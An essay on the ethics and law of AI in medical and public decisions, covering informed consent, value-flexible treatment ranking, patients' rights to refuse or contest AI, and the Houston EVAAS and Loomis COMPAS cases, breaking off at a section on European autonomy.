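Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, describes a hypothetical man with prostate cancer whose doctor recommends removing the prostate rather than monitoring the tumour. She explains the operation carefully, including the risks of erectile dysfunction and incontinence, and he agrees to it. She doesn't mention that she based her recommendation on an AI system's analysis of his age, tumour size and other details in his medical record. Cohen asks whether she has obtained his informed consent.

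The man's consent seems to meet the usual conditions. He agreed on purpose, he understood the operation and its risks, and nobody pressured him. But the software had already ranked his options, and any such ranking depends on how much extra life is worth compared with, say, staying continent. If the software put survival first, he agreed to the "best" treatment without learning that "best" meant longest life. If the doctor also felt unable to reject the ranking, neither of them chose what mattered most. Gerdes (2025) calls a similar danger "double paternalism," in which the doctor follows a recommendation she can't understand and the patient then follows the doctor.

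### Which outcome counts as best?

In recent decades, medicine has moved away from paternalism, or overruling patients for their own good. *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism* quotes the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall, who argues that AI could bring it back "in a different guise." Her example is Watson for Oncology, which IBM marketed to cancer doctors. According to *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, it sorted chemotherapy regimens into three groups: recommended, for consideration and not recommended. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* notes that it ranked treatments by how much they lengthened life and did not consider quality of life.

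McDougall objects that the priority given to living longer was not the patient's own, and that it was hard to see. A list headed "recommended" looks like a medical finding, so a doctor and patient may not notice that it contains a judgement about what makes a life go well. They can still discuss the list, but McDougall thinks that is too late, because the patient's values should shape the ranking from the start. She has a point, because the list leaves patients who care more about comfort than about living as long as possible to argue against it.

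The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci replied that McDougall confuses advice with decisions, since Watson only advised the people who made the decisions. *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility* (Debrabander and Mertes, 2021) revisits the dispute. Di Nucci's distinction is sound, but it protects the patient only if the doctor is free to reject the advice. The sepsis alert that Melissa Beebe received was only a prediction, yet she believed that a hospital rule obliged her to act on it.

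Doctors have always ranked treatments by their own values, and surgeons may be too fond of surgery. McDougall accepts that many decisions are not shared even without AI. A patient who suspects her surgeon of such a bias can ask another doctor, but if both doctors use the same software, she will get the same ranking from each.

### Two treatments

Suppose a patient with advanced cancer can choose between two treatments. Treatment A would give her 24 months to live, 10 of them in severe pain. Treatment B would give her 18 months, 2 of them in severe pain. Let *v* be the value she places on a month in severe pain, as a fraction of a comfortable month. The treatments are then worth, in comfortable months:

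- Treatment A: 14 + 10*v*
- Treatment B: 16 + 2*v*

| Value of a month in severe pain (*v*) | Treatment A | Treatment B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pain makes no difference) | 24 | 18 | A |
| 0.5 | 19 | 17 | A |
| 0.25 | 16.5 | 16.5 | Tie |
| 0.1 | 15 | 16.2 | B |

A system that ranks treatments by length of life sets *v* at 1 for everyone. It therefore recommends the wrong treatment to every patient whose *v* is below 0.25, even if all its predictions are correct.

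The medical estimates still matter. If B gave 20 months instead of 18, with 2 of them still in severe pain, the two options would tie at a *v* of 0.5 instead of 0.25. A patient with a *v* of 0.4 should then switch from A to B, although her values haven't changed. The formula also leaves out some reasons for choosing. Someone who badly wants to see a grandchild born in 20 months might reasonably choose A however much she dreads the pain.

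### Asking for the patient's own weights

McDougall does not want hospitals to give up on such systems. She proposes "value-flexible" AI, which would rank treatments by the patient's own priorities. This answers her objection well, but it would require more than adding a question to the screen.

The system has to predict each outcome separately. If developers train it to copy the treatments that experts chose, its recommendations will mix in the experts' priorities, and nobody can take them out. Watson learned from cancer specialists in this way. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* (Zhang and Zhang, 2023) reports that its recommendations came from a few experts in each type of cancer and that its training cases were hypothetical patients. Developers would also need good data on pain, which hospitals usually record less reliably than deaths. The system must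 not discard any reasonable treatment before it has asked what the patient wants.

Few people could state their *v*, so they need a question they can answer. The patient above could consider whether six more months of life would be worth eight more months of severe pain, the difference between A and B. Her answer may depend on how she is asked or how she feels that day, so a well-designed system would show her where the ranking reverses and let her change her mind.

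Some patients don't yet know what they want. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* distinguishes three kinds of doctor: those who supply facts and leave the values to the patient, those who help her work out her values, and those who discuss with her what her values should be. *Which AI doctor would you like to see?* reports a proof of concept in which GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, emulated different styles of communication between doctors and patients. A chatbot that helps a patient think about her priorities could be useful, but one that debates them might persuade her to adopt priorities that aren't her own. Changing how a chatbot speaks also doesn't change how a separate system ranks treatments.

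### What the patient needs to be told

*Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* explains that some American states require doctors to disclose what a reasonable physician would, while others require them to disclose what a reasonable patient would find significant. Cohen concludes that, under either standard, doctors generally don't have to reveal that AI helped them form a recommendation. Doctors also draw on journal articles, lectures they partly remember and recent patients, and nobody expects them to list all of these sources.

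Cohen considers the objection that a patient would want to know if her doctor had consulted an astrologer, and answers that an unexplained AI system is more like aspirin. Doctors can recommend aspirin without knowing how it works, as long as they have good reason to believe that it works. This comparison is convincing for a well-tested system, but less so for one that a hospital bought based on the vendor's figures.

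Cohen finds the argument for telling patients about AI more plausible when the system is opaque, when it plays an outsized part in the decision, when the hospital uses it to save money, or when the case involves surgery. A doctor who falsely denied using AI when a patient asked might also be liable. Courts have sometimes found a breach of consent when someone other than the agreed surgeon operated, and Cohen thinks the comparison with AI is stronger when the doctor adopts its recommendation more automatically. By that reasoning, patients have a stronger claim to be told about AI when their doctors feel less able to reject its recommendations.

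Cohen objects to telling every patient about every system, because a long list of disclosures makes the important ones harder to notice and a vague sentence about machine learning would satisfy a formal requirement without informing anyone. Disclosure could also lead patients to distrust good advice. A colleague suggested first asking patients whether they wanted to know how the doctor had reached the recommendation, but Cohen doubts that people can judge this before they know what the information is.

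The prostate patient needs to know which outcome the system prioritised and whether his doctor would have recommended surgery without it. Hearing the words "machine learning" would probably be of little use to him. The doctor could tell him that the ranking favours survival and that monitoring might suit him better if he cares more about avoiding incontinence. This takes one sentence and fits doctors' existing duty to explain benefits, risks and alternatives.

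European law now requires more disclosure than Cohen found in American law. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, the EU's AI Act has required disclosure since 2 August 2026 when a patient interacts directly with an AI system, and a 2025 Italian law requires it whenever AI is used in a patient's care. The Italian rule would cover the prostate patient, but the EU rule apparently would not, because he did not interact directly with the system. The review recommends that doctors disclose AI use when it meaningfully influences a diagnosis, prognosis or choice of treatment.

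Scholars also disagree about whether disclosure is a good remedy for bias. American hospitals used an algorithm to pick patients for extra care, but it predicted how much patients would cost instead of how ill they were. Hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Correcting it would have raised the share of Black patients in the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%. *Race in the Machine* argues that racial justice may require a consent process that tells people of colour about such technology. Cohen replies, in effect, that an ordinary doctor could not have known about this bias and that regulators should look for it before hospitals buy the software.

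Both could be right, since a patient may deserve to know about a danger she can't be expected to fix. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, want bioethicists to separate autonomy from justice and from the duty to benefit patients. That separation is useful here because a hospital that warns patients about a biased system respects their autonomy a little but still uses the system.

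### Refusing or contesting an AI diagnosis

The ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm have argued that patients should be able to insist on a diagnosis and treatment plan made entirely by physicians. In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (2023), they say the best justification for this right is that it protects citizens as political actors. It lets people act on their concerns about AI's role in future society, provided those concerns are rational and meet the standards of public debate. Patients can also use it to avoid inaccurate or biased diagnoses.

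The proviso is awkward because a hospital that applied it would have to examine each patient's reasons for refusing AI, although a competent patient may refuse an operation for no reason. Individual autonomy seems a simpler basis for the right to refuse AI, because it doesn't require anyone to decide which fears about technology are reasonable.

Ploug and Holm also doubt that refusal protects patients well. A patient who refuses AI avoids its mistakes but does nothing to correct them, and she gives up its benefits. As those benefits grow, fewer people will want to refuse. Ploug and Holm therefore propose a right to a second opinion, which could come from another, independent AI system. An AI second opinion would be especially useful in an emergency, when there is no time to bring in another doctor. But the second system has to make different mistakes from the first. If developers trained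 both on the same hospital's records, the patient might be reassured when the two systems agree, even though their agreement would be weak evidence that the first was right.

To contest a diagnosis, a patient needs something to contest it with. Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, set out 13 pieces of information that she should be able to obtain:

| What she might contest | What she could ask to know |
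|---|---|
| The use of her data | The types of data and their sources |
| Bias | The training data, who labelled them, and what tests for bias the system has had |
| Performance | How well the system performs and how anyone established this; the main indicators behind her diagnosis, the alternatives, and what would lead to a new decision |
| The division of labour | What the AI did, what health professionals did, and who is legally responsible |

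Most patients won't want all of this information, so Ploug and Holm propose that clinicians volunteer only that they used AI advice. Developers and hospitals would have to keep the rest available.

The list is designed for diagnosis. A patient choosing a treatment would also need to know which outcome the system uses to rank her options. She might ask whether her doctor was free to disagree, since knowing that a professional "partly" made the decision doesn't tell her whether the professional could have recommended anything else.

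### The costs of refusal

A patient who refuses a good AI system may get a worse diagnosis. That alone doesn't remove her right to refuse, since patients may refuse even life-saving surgery. But unlike a patient who refuses surgery, she is still asking the doctor for care, but without the AI. Doctors have no duty to provide care they consider harmful or futile, and other patients need their time. If a radiologist takes 5 minutes to read a scan with AI and 10 without it, 100 refusals take an extra 500 minutes, enough to read another 100 scans with AI.

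Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, distinguish two kinds of request. A patient who doesn't want her records sent to an outside company has a strong claim, because she is asking the hospital not to do something. Her claim is weaker if she wants a complete set of services without AI, because she is then asking for staff and equipment. They advise clinicians to find out what the patient objects to and which uses of AI they can reasonably avoid. They add that refusal may be rational for someone from a group that is poorly represented in the system's data.

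This compromise is sensible, but *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* argues that a right to refuse is meaningful only if a clinically reasonable alternative exists. If doctors lose skills as they rely on AI, the alternative will get worse, and refusing will become more dangerous. Hospitals therefore have a reason to do some work without AI even when patients haven't refused it, so that doctors stay in practice.

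The law on a patient's right to refuse the use of AI is unsettled. According to *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement*, a patient in Britain can refuse treatment because she distrusts AI, but it is less clear that she can stop a laboratory from using AI to analyse her tissue sample. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* finds that neither the EU nor the Council of Europe explicitly recognises a patient's right to refuse automated medical decisions.

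### What patients expect

Patients have noticed that pressure on their doctors could affect them. Spurway, Flanagan and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence–Supported Shared Decision-Making in UK Primary Care*, interviewed 18 people in England's West Midlands, each with at least two long-term conditions. The interviewees looked at a prototype that helped an imaginary patient choose an antidepressant by comparing the drugs' likely effects on her depression and her other conditions.

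Some feared that doctors would feel pressured to follow the tool even when they did not fully agree with it. A 71-year-old man asked whether the doctor would be under pressure "to conform to the given algorithm" and worried that the doctor would overlook the patient's social and psychological circumstances. Another man wondered whether the tool was meant to improve care or to save the health service money. Others welcomed the tool as a prompt, and a 65-year-old woman imagined it reminding a doctor about a patient's kidneys.

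These fears resemble those of the few West Midlands clinicians who told Cooper and colleagues they worried about the legal consequences of rejecting a recommendation. Neither group was describing experience with such a tool. Spurway and colleagues held their interviews in early 2024 and showed people a static document, so the answers show what patients expect. They also show that there is already little room for a shared decision. Several patients doubted that a ten-minute appointment was long enough, and a tool that asked about their values would take up some of that time. One patient did not know what the abbreviations for common blood tests meant.

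Swedish professionals had similarly mixed expectations. Auf, Nygren and colleagues (2025), in *Healthcare Professionals' perspectives on AI-driven decision support in young adult mental health*, analysed interviews with psychologists, nurses and others who work with young adults. The interviewees hoped AI would help them identify patients' preferences and motivation, but feared losing clinical autonomy and their patients' trust. Their answers covered 15 of the 23 elements in a list of what shared decision-making involves. Of the nine elements that the list treats as essential steps, they mainly raised four. These four did not include presenting the options or discussing their pros and cons, the steps that a ranked list of options is most likely to affect. The interviewers asked about AI in general, so the interviewees may not have thought of those two steps.

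Interviews like these can't show whether AI changes the decisions that patients and doctors make together. A trial could test this by asking patients what they care about before anyone sees a ranking, then randomly assigning them to a consultation with no ranking, a standard ranking, or a ranking based on their own weights. With the two cancer treatments above, researchers would count how many patients with a *v* below 0.25 still received treatment A.

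## When is it wrong to impose an algorithmic decision on someone?

Unlike a patient, who may refuse even a good treatment, a teacher can't refuse the rating her school district gives her, and a defendant can't refuse the risk score that a judge reads before sentencing him. The lack of a veto doesn't by itself make such decisions wrong, because courts and employers have always made decisions about people without their agreement. A thief must serve his sentence whether or not he accepts it, and a school may dismiss a bad teacher who sincerely believes she is a good one.

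Whether a decision harms someone doesn't determine whether it wrongs them. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Some Cases, Some Ground Clearing*, point out that any teacher who loses her job is harmed, whether or not she deserved to lose it. They also think a decision can wrong someone without harming him. A Wisconsin judge sent Eric Loomis to prison after seeing his high risk score. Loomis had a violent record and might well have received the same sentence without the score, but they argue that the judge's use of it still wronged him.

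### What people could reasonably endorse

In *Algorithms and Autonomy*, Rubel, Castro and Pham start from the idea that autonomous people work out for themselves what matters and try to live by it. Respecting this ability means treating people in ways they could accept. Subjecting people to an algorithmic system is therefore permissible only under principles that each of them "could reasonably endorse."

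People can't veto a rule just by objecting to it, because what matters is whether they could reasonably endorse it. Rubel and colleagues follow the political philosopher John Rawls in calling people reasonable if they will abide by fair terms of cooperation as long as others do too. They also take from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon the idea that a person must compare her own burden with the burdens that the alternatives would put on others. A weak teacher would rather keep her job, but she trained for a profession whose purpose is to educate children, and she can see why schools shouldn't keep teachers who fail at it. She could reasonably endorse a rule under which she loses her job, even if she objects when she is dismissed.

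Whether people could endorse a particular system depends on four factors:

- how reliable it is;
- whether it judges people on things they can't control, or shouldn't have to;
- how much is at stake for them;
- whether it puts an unjustified extra burden on some of them.

Suppose two teachers get low scores, one because she set work unrelated to the curriculum and the other because her classroom has no air conditioning. Only the first is responsible for her score. The second could perhaps have repaired the air conditioner herself, but it would be unreasonable to expect that of a teacher. The stakes affect how much the other factors matter. Teachers might accept an unreliable score that only they see and use to reflect on their lessons, but they could hardly endorse being dismissed because of it. An extra burden is unjustified if, for example, it is arbitrary or adds to a disadvantage that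 a group already has.

Rubel and colleagues offer no formula for combining the factors and say that a system that passes may still be wrong for other reasons. Two people could agree about a system's error rate and stakes but still disagree about whether anyone could reasonably endorse it.

### Houston's teacher ratings

From 2011 to 2015 the Houston Independent School District in Texas rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a statistical model owned by the software company SAS. The model compared the progress of a teacher's pupils on standardised tests with the state average. The district then divided each teacher's score by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, and put anyone below −2 in the lowest of five bands. If the errors followed a normal distribution, even a perfectly designed model would put about 23 of every 1,000 exactly average teachers in that band by chance.

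In 2012 the district set a goal of keeping no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective and evaluated principals on whether it met the goal. It "exited" between 20 and 25 percent of these teachers in each of the three school years from 2011 to 2014.

Nobody in Houston could check a teacher's score. SAS kept its code secret from both the district and the teachers, and the district did not audit the results. An expert witness for the teachers could not reproduce the scores, despite having far more access than any teacher had. The district also would not promptly correct a mistake in one teacher's score. A correction would have meant paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might have changed everyone else's score too.

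The teachers' union and several teachers sued in 2014, and the district asked the court to rule in its favour without a trial. In May 2017, in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas granted that request on every claim but one. The surviving claim concerned procedural due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the government takes away someone's liberty or property, which can include a public job. The judge thought the teachers needed a chance to test their scores, even though Texas law already gave them a hearing at which they could question witnesses. He compared them to two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory samples were gone. An appeals court had held that the controllers needed a chance to test the samples themselves.

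The judge rejected the claim that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching. He wrote that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools," and one of the teachers' experts had agreed that the scores correlated with teachers' effects on test results.

The judge held only that the district was not entitled to win before trial, not that it had violated the teachers' rights, as Rubel and colleagues write. The district settled that October, before any trial, and paid $237,000 in legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). The main term was that the district would not use such scores to dismiss a teacher who could not independently test or challenge them, according to *Federal Suit Settlement* by the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the union's national parent.

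Rubel and colleagues argue that EVAAS fails on all four factors. The scores were unreliable, teachers were not responsible for typing errors or faulty code, and their jobs and reputations were at stake. As evidence of an unequal burden, they cite an analysis of EVAAS in Ohio, where two-thirds of low-poverty school districts had positive scores and two-thirds of high-poverty districts had negative ones.

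The argument about stakes is clearly right, but the one about reliability needs revising. The court record shows that nobody could tell how often the scores were wrong, not that they were often wrong. A better argument is that no teacher could reasonably endorse losing her job over a score of unknown accuracy when the district could have insisted on a way to check it. The Ohio figures are also ambiguous, because richer districts may attract better teachers. But that is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the American Statistical Association reports that teachers account for only about 1 to 14 percent of the variation in pupils' test scores.

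### State v. Loomis

In February 2013, someone in a stolen car fired a shotgun into a house in La Crosse, Wisconsin. Police caught Loomis and another man after the car crashed. Loomis denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with results from COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool made by the company Northpointe. COMPAS rated Loomis a high risk for both general and violent reoffending. The report warned that the scores were not suitable for deciding the severity of a sentence. The prosecution urged the judge to use them anyway, and the judge mentioned them when sentencing Loomis to two consecutive prison terms.

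Loomis argued on appeal that he could not check his COMPAS scores because the formula was a trade secret, that the scores described groups of offenders and not him, and that COMPAS wrongly took his gender into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that Loomis could check most of the information behind his scores, since it came from public records or his own answers. The trial judge had also given independent reasons for the sentence, so the scores had not determined whether Loomis could be supervised safely in the community. *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, published by equivant, the company that sells COMPAS, stresses this last point.

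The court did restrict how judges may use the scores. According to *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing*, in Today's General Counsel, judges must be warned that the formula is secret, that nobody has validated it in Wisconsin, and that some studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates Black offenders as high risk. A score may help a judge decide who qualifies for a diversion programme or set the terms of probation, but it can't justify a longer or shorter sentence.

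This compromise protects defendants less than it appears to. A judge who has read a high score can give other reasons for a long sentence, and no one, including the judge, could easily tell whether the score made a difference. A score may also still influence the choice between prison and supervision in the community, which can matter more to a defendant than an extra year on his sentence.

Rubel and colleagues conclude that defendants could not reasonably endorse the use of COMPAS in sentencing. Researchers associated with Northpointe, which designed the tool, found it accurate in about 68 percent of cases, which is moderately reliable. But its questionnaire asks whether a defendant's parents separated and whether a relative was ever in jail, and the stakes are very high. Using the same answers only to offer drug treatment or housing would be much less objectionable, and closer to the tool's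 intended purpose. The argument is convincing when applied to punishment, since nobody deserves a longer sentence because his father went to prison. It is less convincing when a judge is trying to protect the public, because the judge then needs to know how dangerous the defendant is as well as how much he is to blame.

On gender, they agree with the court. Men commit certain crimes more often than women, so a tool that ignored gender could overestimate the risk that women pose. Race is harder. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants high risk about twice as often as White ones. Northpointe replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate, whatever their race. Both can be true, as Rubel and colleagues show with an imaginary tool:

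| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, reoffended | 160 | 40 |
| High risk, did not reoffend | 40 | 10 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 20 | 20 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 80 | 80 |

A high score means an 80 percent chance of reoffending for both groups. But the tool labels 40 of the 120 Black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk (33 percent), compared with 10 of the 90 White defendants who did not (11 percent). These rates differ because 60 percent of the Black defendants and 40 percent of the White defendants count as reoffenders. Rubel and colleagues imagine that police stop and search Black people more often, so part of this difference in reoffending comes from policing. The tool would then add to a disadvantage Black defendants already had.

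Loomis is White, so he did not bear the racial burden. His own complaint rests on the stakes and on factors he was not responsible for. However, if Black defendants could not reasonably endorse a principle, then not everyone could endorse it, so the racial burden counts against using the tool on anybody.

### Power without a check

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit would explain what happened to the Houston teachers differently. He defines freedom as the absence of domination. One person dominates another if he can interfere in her choices as he pleases, without having to consider her interests. A slave with a kind master may do whatever she likes for years, but she is still unfree because she depends on his goodwill. On Berlin's view of negative liberty, a master who never interferes does not reduce her liberty.

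Pettit doesn't think people need a veto over decisions to be free from domination. Courts and tax offices constantly interfere with people, but they need not dominate anyone if the people affected share control over the rules and can effectively contest how officials apply them. This distinction between interference and domination fits people subject to algorithmic decisions well. The teachers wanted to be able to find out whether a rating was a mistake and have somebody correct it, but they never asked for a right to reject bad ratings.

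On this account, the district dominated its teachers even if every score was correct, because a wrong score would have had the same effect and the teachers could have done nothing about it. The settlement addressed this problem. Loomis was in a better position because he had a lawyer, a judge who gave reasons in public, and an appeal that the state's highest court decided, though none of these let him examine the formula. In *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) draw on the same tradition and treat freedom as undominated self-government, so they see domination as adding to their account rather than competing with it.

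### Decisions nobody can plan for

People also need to know what decisions about them depend on. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (Vaassen, 2022) defines an algorithm as opaque to someone to the extent that she can't grasp what causes its results. If I don't know that I was turned down for a job because of weak references, I can't predict that similar employers will reject me too, and I won't know to look for better references. Opacity in decisions about careers, university places or large insurance premiums therefore makes it harder for people to shape their lives around their own goals.

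Solving this problem does not require publishing the computer code. Applicants need to know which changes to their applications would reliably change the result, and researchers can often find this out by varying the inputs and watching the outputs. Telling applicants about only one such change may not be enough, because some people may be unable to make it. Someone turned down for a mortgage might find it easier to get a better-paid job than to move to another postcode.

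Houston's teachers made almost the same complaint in court, arguing that the system was too vague to show them how to get higher ratings. The judge rejected this claim on the grounds that teachers knew a low score could lead to dismissal and had general information about how the model worked. That may be right as constitutional law, but a teacher who knows only that her pupils' scores should rise faster doesn't know what to change in her lessons.

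Vaassen's account explains less about Loomis. Much of what COMPAS measured was in his past, and he couldn't have changed his age at first arrest even if Northpointe had published the exact weight COMPAS gave it. Rubel and colleagues argue that he still had a claim to understand why he was in prison, whether or not he could use the information. They think the courts largely met this claim, because the trial judge had explained the sentence in the judge's own words. But to prepare an appeal, he also needed to know whether his data were accurate and what would have lowered his score.

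Vaassen accepts that openness has drawbacks. If students learn that a recruitment system favours members of debating clubs, many will join only to impress it, and membership will stop being a sign of skill. If the system favours graduates of expensive universities, publishing this mostly helps people who can afford the fees. *Personal autonomy as an ethical foundation for opaque algorithmic decision systems* also accepts that opacity in principle erodes autonomy but holds that a missing explanation can sometimes be justified.

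### Accurate but unexplained, explained but wrong

Vaassen imagines GOV-1, a system that uses a questionnaire to select people for all government jobs. No human team or other algorithm chooses better candidates. Anyone it rejects can ask for a review that doesn't use AI, and the government takes responsibility for mistakes. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers, so a student who wants a government career can't tell whether to work for higher grades or spend a year abroad.

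Pettit would probably find little domination here, because applicants can contest the results. Rubel and colleagues' four factors might not reveal a problem either, if an auditor privately confirmed that GOV-1 didn't use things applicants couldn't control and didn't unfairly burden any group. But they separately hold that a person has a claim to information about a system that restricts an important part of her life, if the information would help her correct or reduce the effects. The student has such a claim, though stronger considerations can outweigh it.

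With GOV-1, the student knows that something she does matters but not what it is. Vaassen is right that this is a real loss, and accuracy and an appeals process don't make up for it. A lottery for government posts would leave her with just as little influence over the result, and lotteries don't seem to insult anyone's autonomy, which might suggest that nobody is entitled to know how to win a job. But in a lottery she would know that preparation was useless and could spend her time on something else.

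Rubel and colleagues describe the real case of Catherine Taylor of Arkansas, who lost a job at the Red Cross because a background check listed a charge of intending to make and sell methamphetamine. The charge was against another Catherine Taylor, in Illinois. ChoicePoint, the company responsible, had enough information to tell the two women apart, but its instant search didn't use it. ChoicePoint said it couldn't alter the sources of its data, so the same error would appear in the next instant report. Taylor later found at least ten other companies giving out inaccurate reports about her.

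Once Taylor had seen the report, she knew why she had lost the job. Vaassen's account therefore explains little of what was still wrong, though Vaassen never claims that opacity is the only way to wrong someone. Rubel and colleagues' factors do identify the problem, since the report was false, blamed her for another person's conduct and lost her a job. Rubel and colleagues add that people have a claim to correct false information used in important decisions about them, which European data-protection law also recognises. Pettit's account best explains why ChoicePoint's refusal was worse than the original mistake. Any large database will confuse some people with the same name, but if ChoicePoint had been obliged to fix the record when Taylor complained, the error would not have left her at the company's mercy.

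### Are these just complaints about fairness or due process?

Rubel and colleagues argue that "fair" is usually the conclusion of an argument, in reply to the objection that the teachers and Taylor suffered ordinary unfairness and that autonomy adds nothing to the explanation. A system is fair if everyone could reasonably endorse it, but we have to know what makes it endorsable before we can call it fair. Statistical measures of fairness don't remove this need, because they conflict. The imaginary risk tool treats the two races equally by Northpointe's measure and unequally by ProPublica's, and someone has to explain which inequality matters.

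They also point out that a system can treat everyone equally badly. Washington, D.C., dismissed teachers with the lowest scores on a rating system called IMPACT, which relied heavily on test results. Even if its errors fell evenly on all teachers, a dismissed teacher could still object to losing her job over an unreliable score.

In *Algorithm Evaluation Without Autonomy*, Hill raises a more difficult objection. He agrees with Rubel and colleagues that these systems are wrong, and for the reasons they give, but he thinks the four factors explain why without a theory of autonomy. Someone who cares only about consequences will object to unreliable, high-stakes decisions because they turn out badly, and someone who cares about good character will object because no virtuous official would make them.

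Hill also offers a counterexample to the test itself. In it, an AI looks after the few survivors of a nuclear war but will torture and kill them all if they ever agree on a moral principle. Nobody could then reasonably endorse a principle that everyone else endorsed too, yet it would surely still be permissible for one survivor to hug another. Rubel and colleagues could answer that their test concerns whether a principle is fair to the people subject to it, not whether it would be safe for them all to adopt it. Hill gives the example little weight, since he thinks a theory that fails in strange cases can still work well for teacher ratings.

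He is right that people can use the four factors without accepting the theory behind them, and a school board probably should. Autonomy matters more in cases where nobody is worse off. If Loomis would have received the same sentence without the score, someone who looks only at consequences has to say the score did him no harm, and can object only to the general practice. Rubel and colleagues can say that the judge wronged Loomis himself. Autonomy can also support a claim to an explanation that comes too late to be of any use. In another of their cases, a landlord refused to let Carmen Arroyo's severely injured son move in with her because of an automated criminal-record check that gave no details. Learning the reason afterwards would not have got him the home he needed, but it would have let her understand what had happened to her family.

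Due process explains the Houston ruling well, but it does not cover all of the teachers' moral complaint. If SAS had published its code, a teacher could have confirmed that the district had correctly applied a poor formula to her, and her procedural claim would have been much weaker. She would still have had the same reasons to think the formula was a bad basis for dismissal. Due process also protects only certain interests, and only against the government. A federal court in Tennessee held that teachers had no protected property interest in a performance bonus, so they could not use due process to challenge the scores that denied them one. The Constitution did not require ChoicePoint, a private company, to give Taylor a hearing.

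## What does the law mean by decisional autonomy, and what does it protect?

American lawyers use "decisional autonomy" to mean a person's freedom to make certain intimate choices without government interference. European judges write of "personal autonomy" and apply the idea to more areas of life. Both ideas grew out of cases on matters such as contraception, medical treatment and dying, and neither gives much help to a nurse who thinks an alert is wrong. Newer laws deal with automated decisions directly, but they mostly regulate what the people around the software do. Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona (2025) observe in *Safeguarding Autonomy* that European regulations often use "autonomy" without an agreed, precise definition, so it is safer to look at what each law forbids.

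### Important decisions and the American Constitution

The usual American formula for decisional autonomy comes from *Whalen v. Roe* (1977), a US Supreme Court case about a computerized record of prescriptions. In 1972 New York passed a law requiring doctors to report every prescription for the most dangerous legal drugs, such as methadone and amphetamines, and the state's health department stored the patients' names and addresses on magnetic tape. Patients and doctors sued, arguing that people were refusing drugs they needed because they feared being labeled addicts. The Court distinguished two interests that earlier cases had both called privacy. One is keeping personal matters from being disclosed. The other is "independence in making certain kinds of important decisions," and the Court's examples concerned marriage, having children, contraception, family relationships and bringing up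 children.

New York won unanimously. The justices accepted that the file had discouraged some patients from using the drugs, including one child who had stopped taking his medication. But pharmacists were still filling about 100,000 of these prescriptions a month, and the state had not banned the drugs or required patients to get an official's consent. The justices contrasted this with an abortion law they had struck down, which required a woman to get the agreement of two extra doctors and a hospital committee.

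This idea of independence is narrow because it depends on who has the authority to decide. Fear hardly counts if the person can still make the decision. The New York computer only stored prescriptions. If it could have blocked them, the patients would have had a stronger argument, but they might still have lost, since the justices said the state could ban particular drugs outright.

The justices also rejected the doctors' claim to practise without state interference, holding that it derives from the patient's rights and is no stronger than they are. Restrictions that made a physician's work "more laborious or less independent," with no effect on the patient, would not violate the Constitution. UC Davis is part of a public university, so the Constitution binds it. But on this reasoning Melissa Beebe had no constitutional right of her own to override the sepsis alert. Any such right belonged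 to her patient, who could presumably have refused the needle himself.

In *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990), the Supreme Court considered whether Nancy Cruzan's parents could have her feeding tube removed. She had been unconscious since a car crash in 1983. The justices assumed that a competent person has a constitutional right to refuse such treatment. However, they let Missouri demand clear and convincing evidence that Cruzan herself would have wanted the tube removed, so her parents had no right simply to decide for her. The justices relied more on "liberty" than on privacy, and Chan Robles' *Privacy after Roe* notes the same change of vocabulary in later cases.

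The Court described autonomy most broadly in *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), when it struck down a law against sex between people of the same sex. The majority wrote that liberty presumes "an autonomy of self" that includes freedom of thought and certain intimate conduct. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), a different majority allowed states to ban abortion. It held that the Constitution protects an unmentioned right only if that right is deeply rooted in the nation's history and tradition. It also objected that a broad right to autonomy could protect drug use and prostitution. The majority said its ruling cast no doubt on cases unrelated to abortion, but Justice Clarence Thomas wanted to reconsider several of them, including *Lawrence*.

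A patient's right to refuse treatment would probably pass the *Dobbs* test, because English and American judges considered unwanted medical treatment battery long before anyone called it a matter of autonomy. A right to have a person rather than a machine make a decision would be harder to defend, because it has little history as a separate right. Until recently, nobody had reason to claim it.

Even a broad right would do little against a private employer's software, because the Fourteenth Amendment forbids only states to deprive people of liberty. Adam Hart's hospital in Nevada is private, so the amendment did not limit what it could tell him to do about a sepsis alert. Justice Potter Stewart, concurring in *Whalen*, pointed out that a person's right "to be let alone by other people" depends largely on state law. For example, a patient can sue a private hospital under state law for battery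 or negligence if it operates on her without consent. Eric Loomis and the Houston teachers were challenging government decisions, but they relied mainly on due process and did not argue that they had a right to decide the sentence or the dismissal themselves.

### Personal autonomy in Europe

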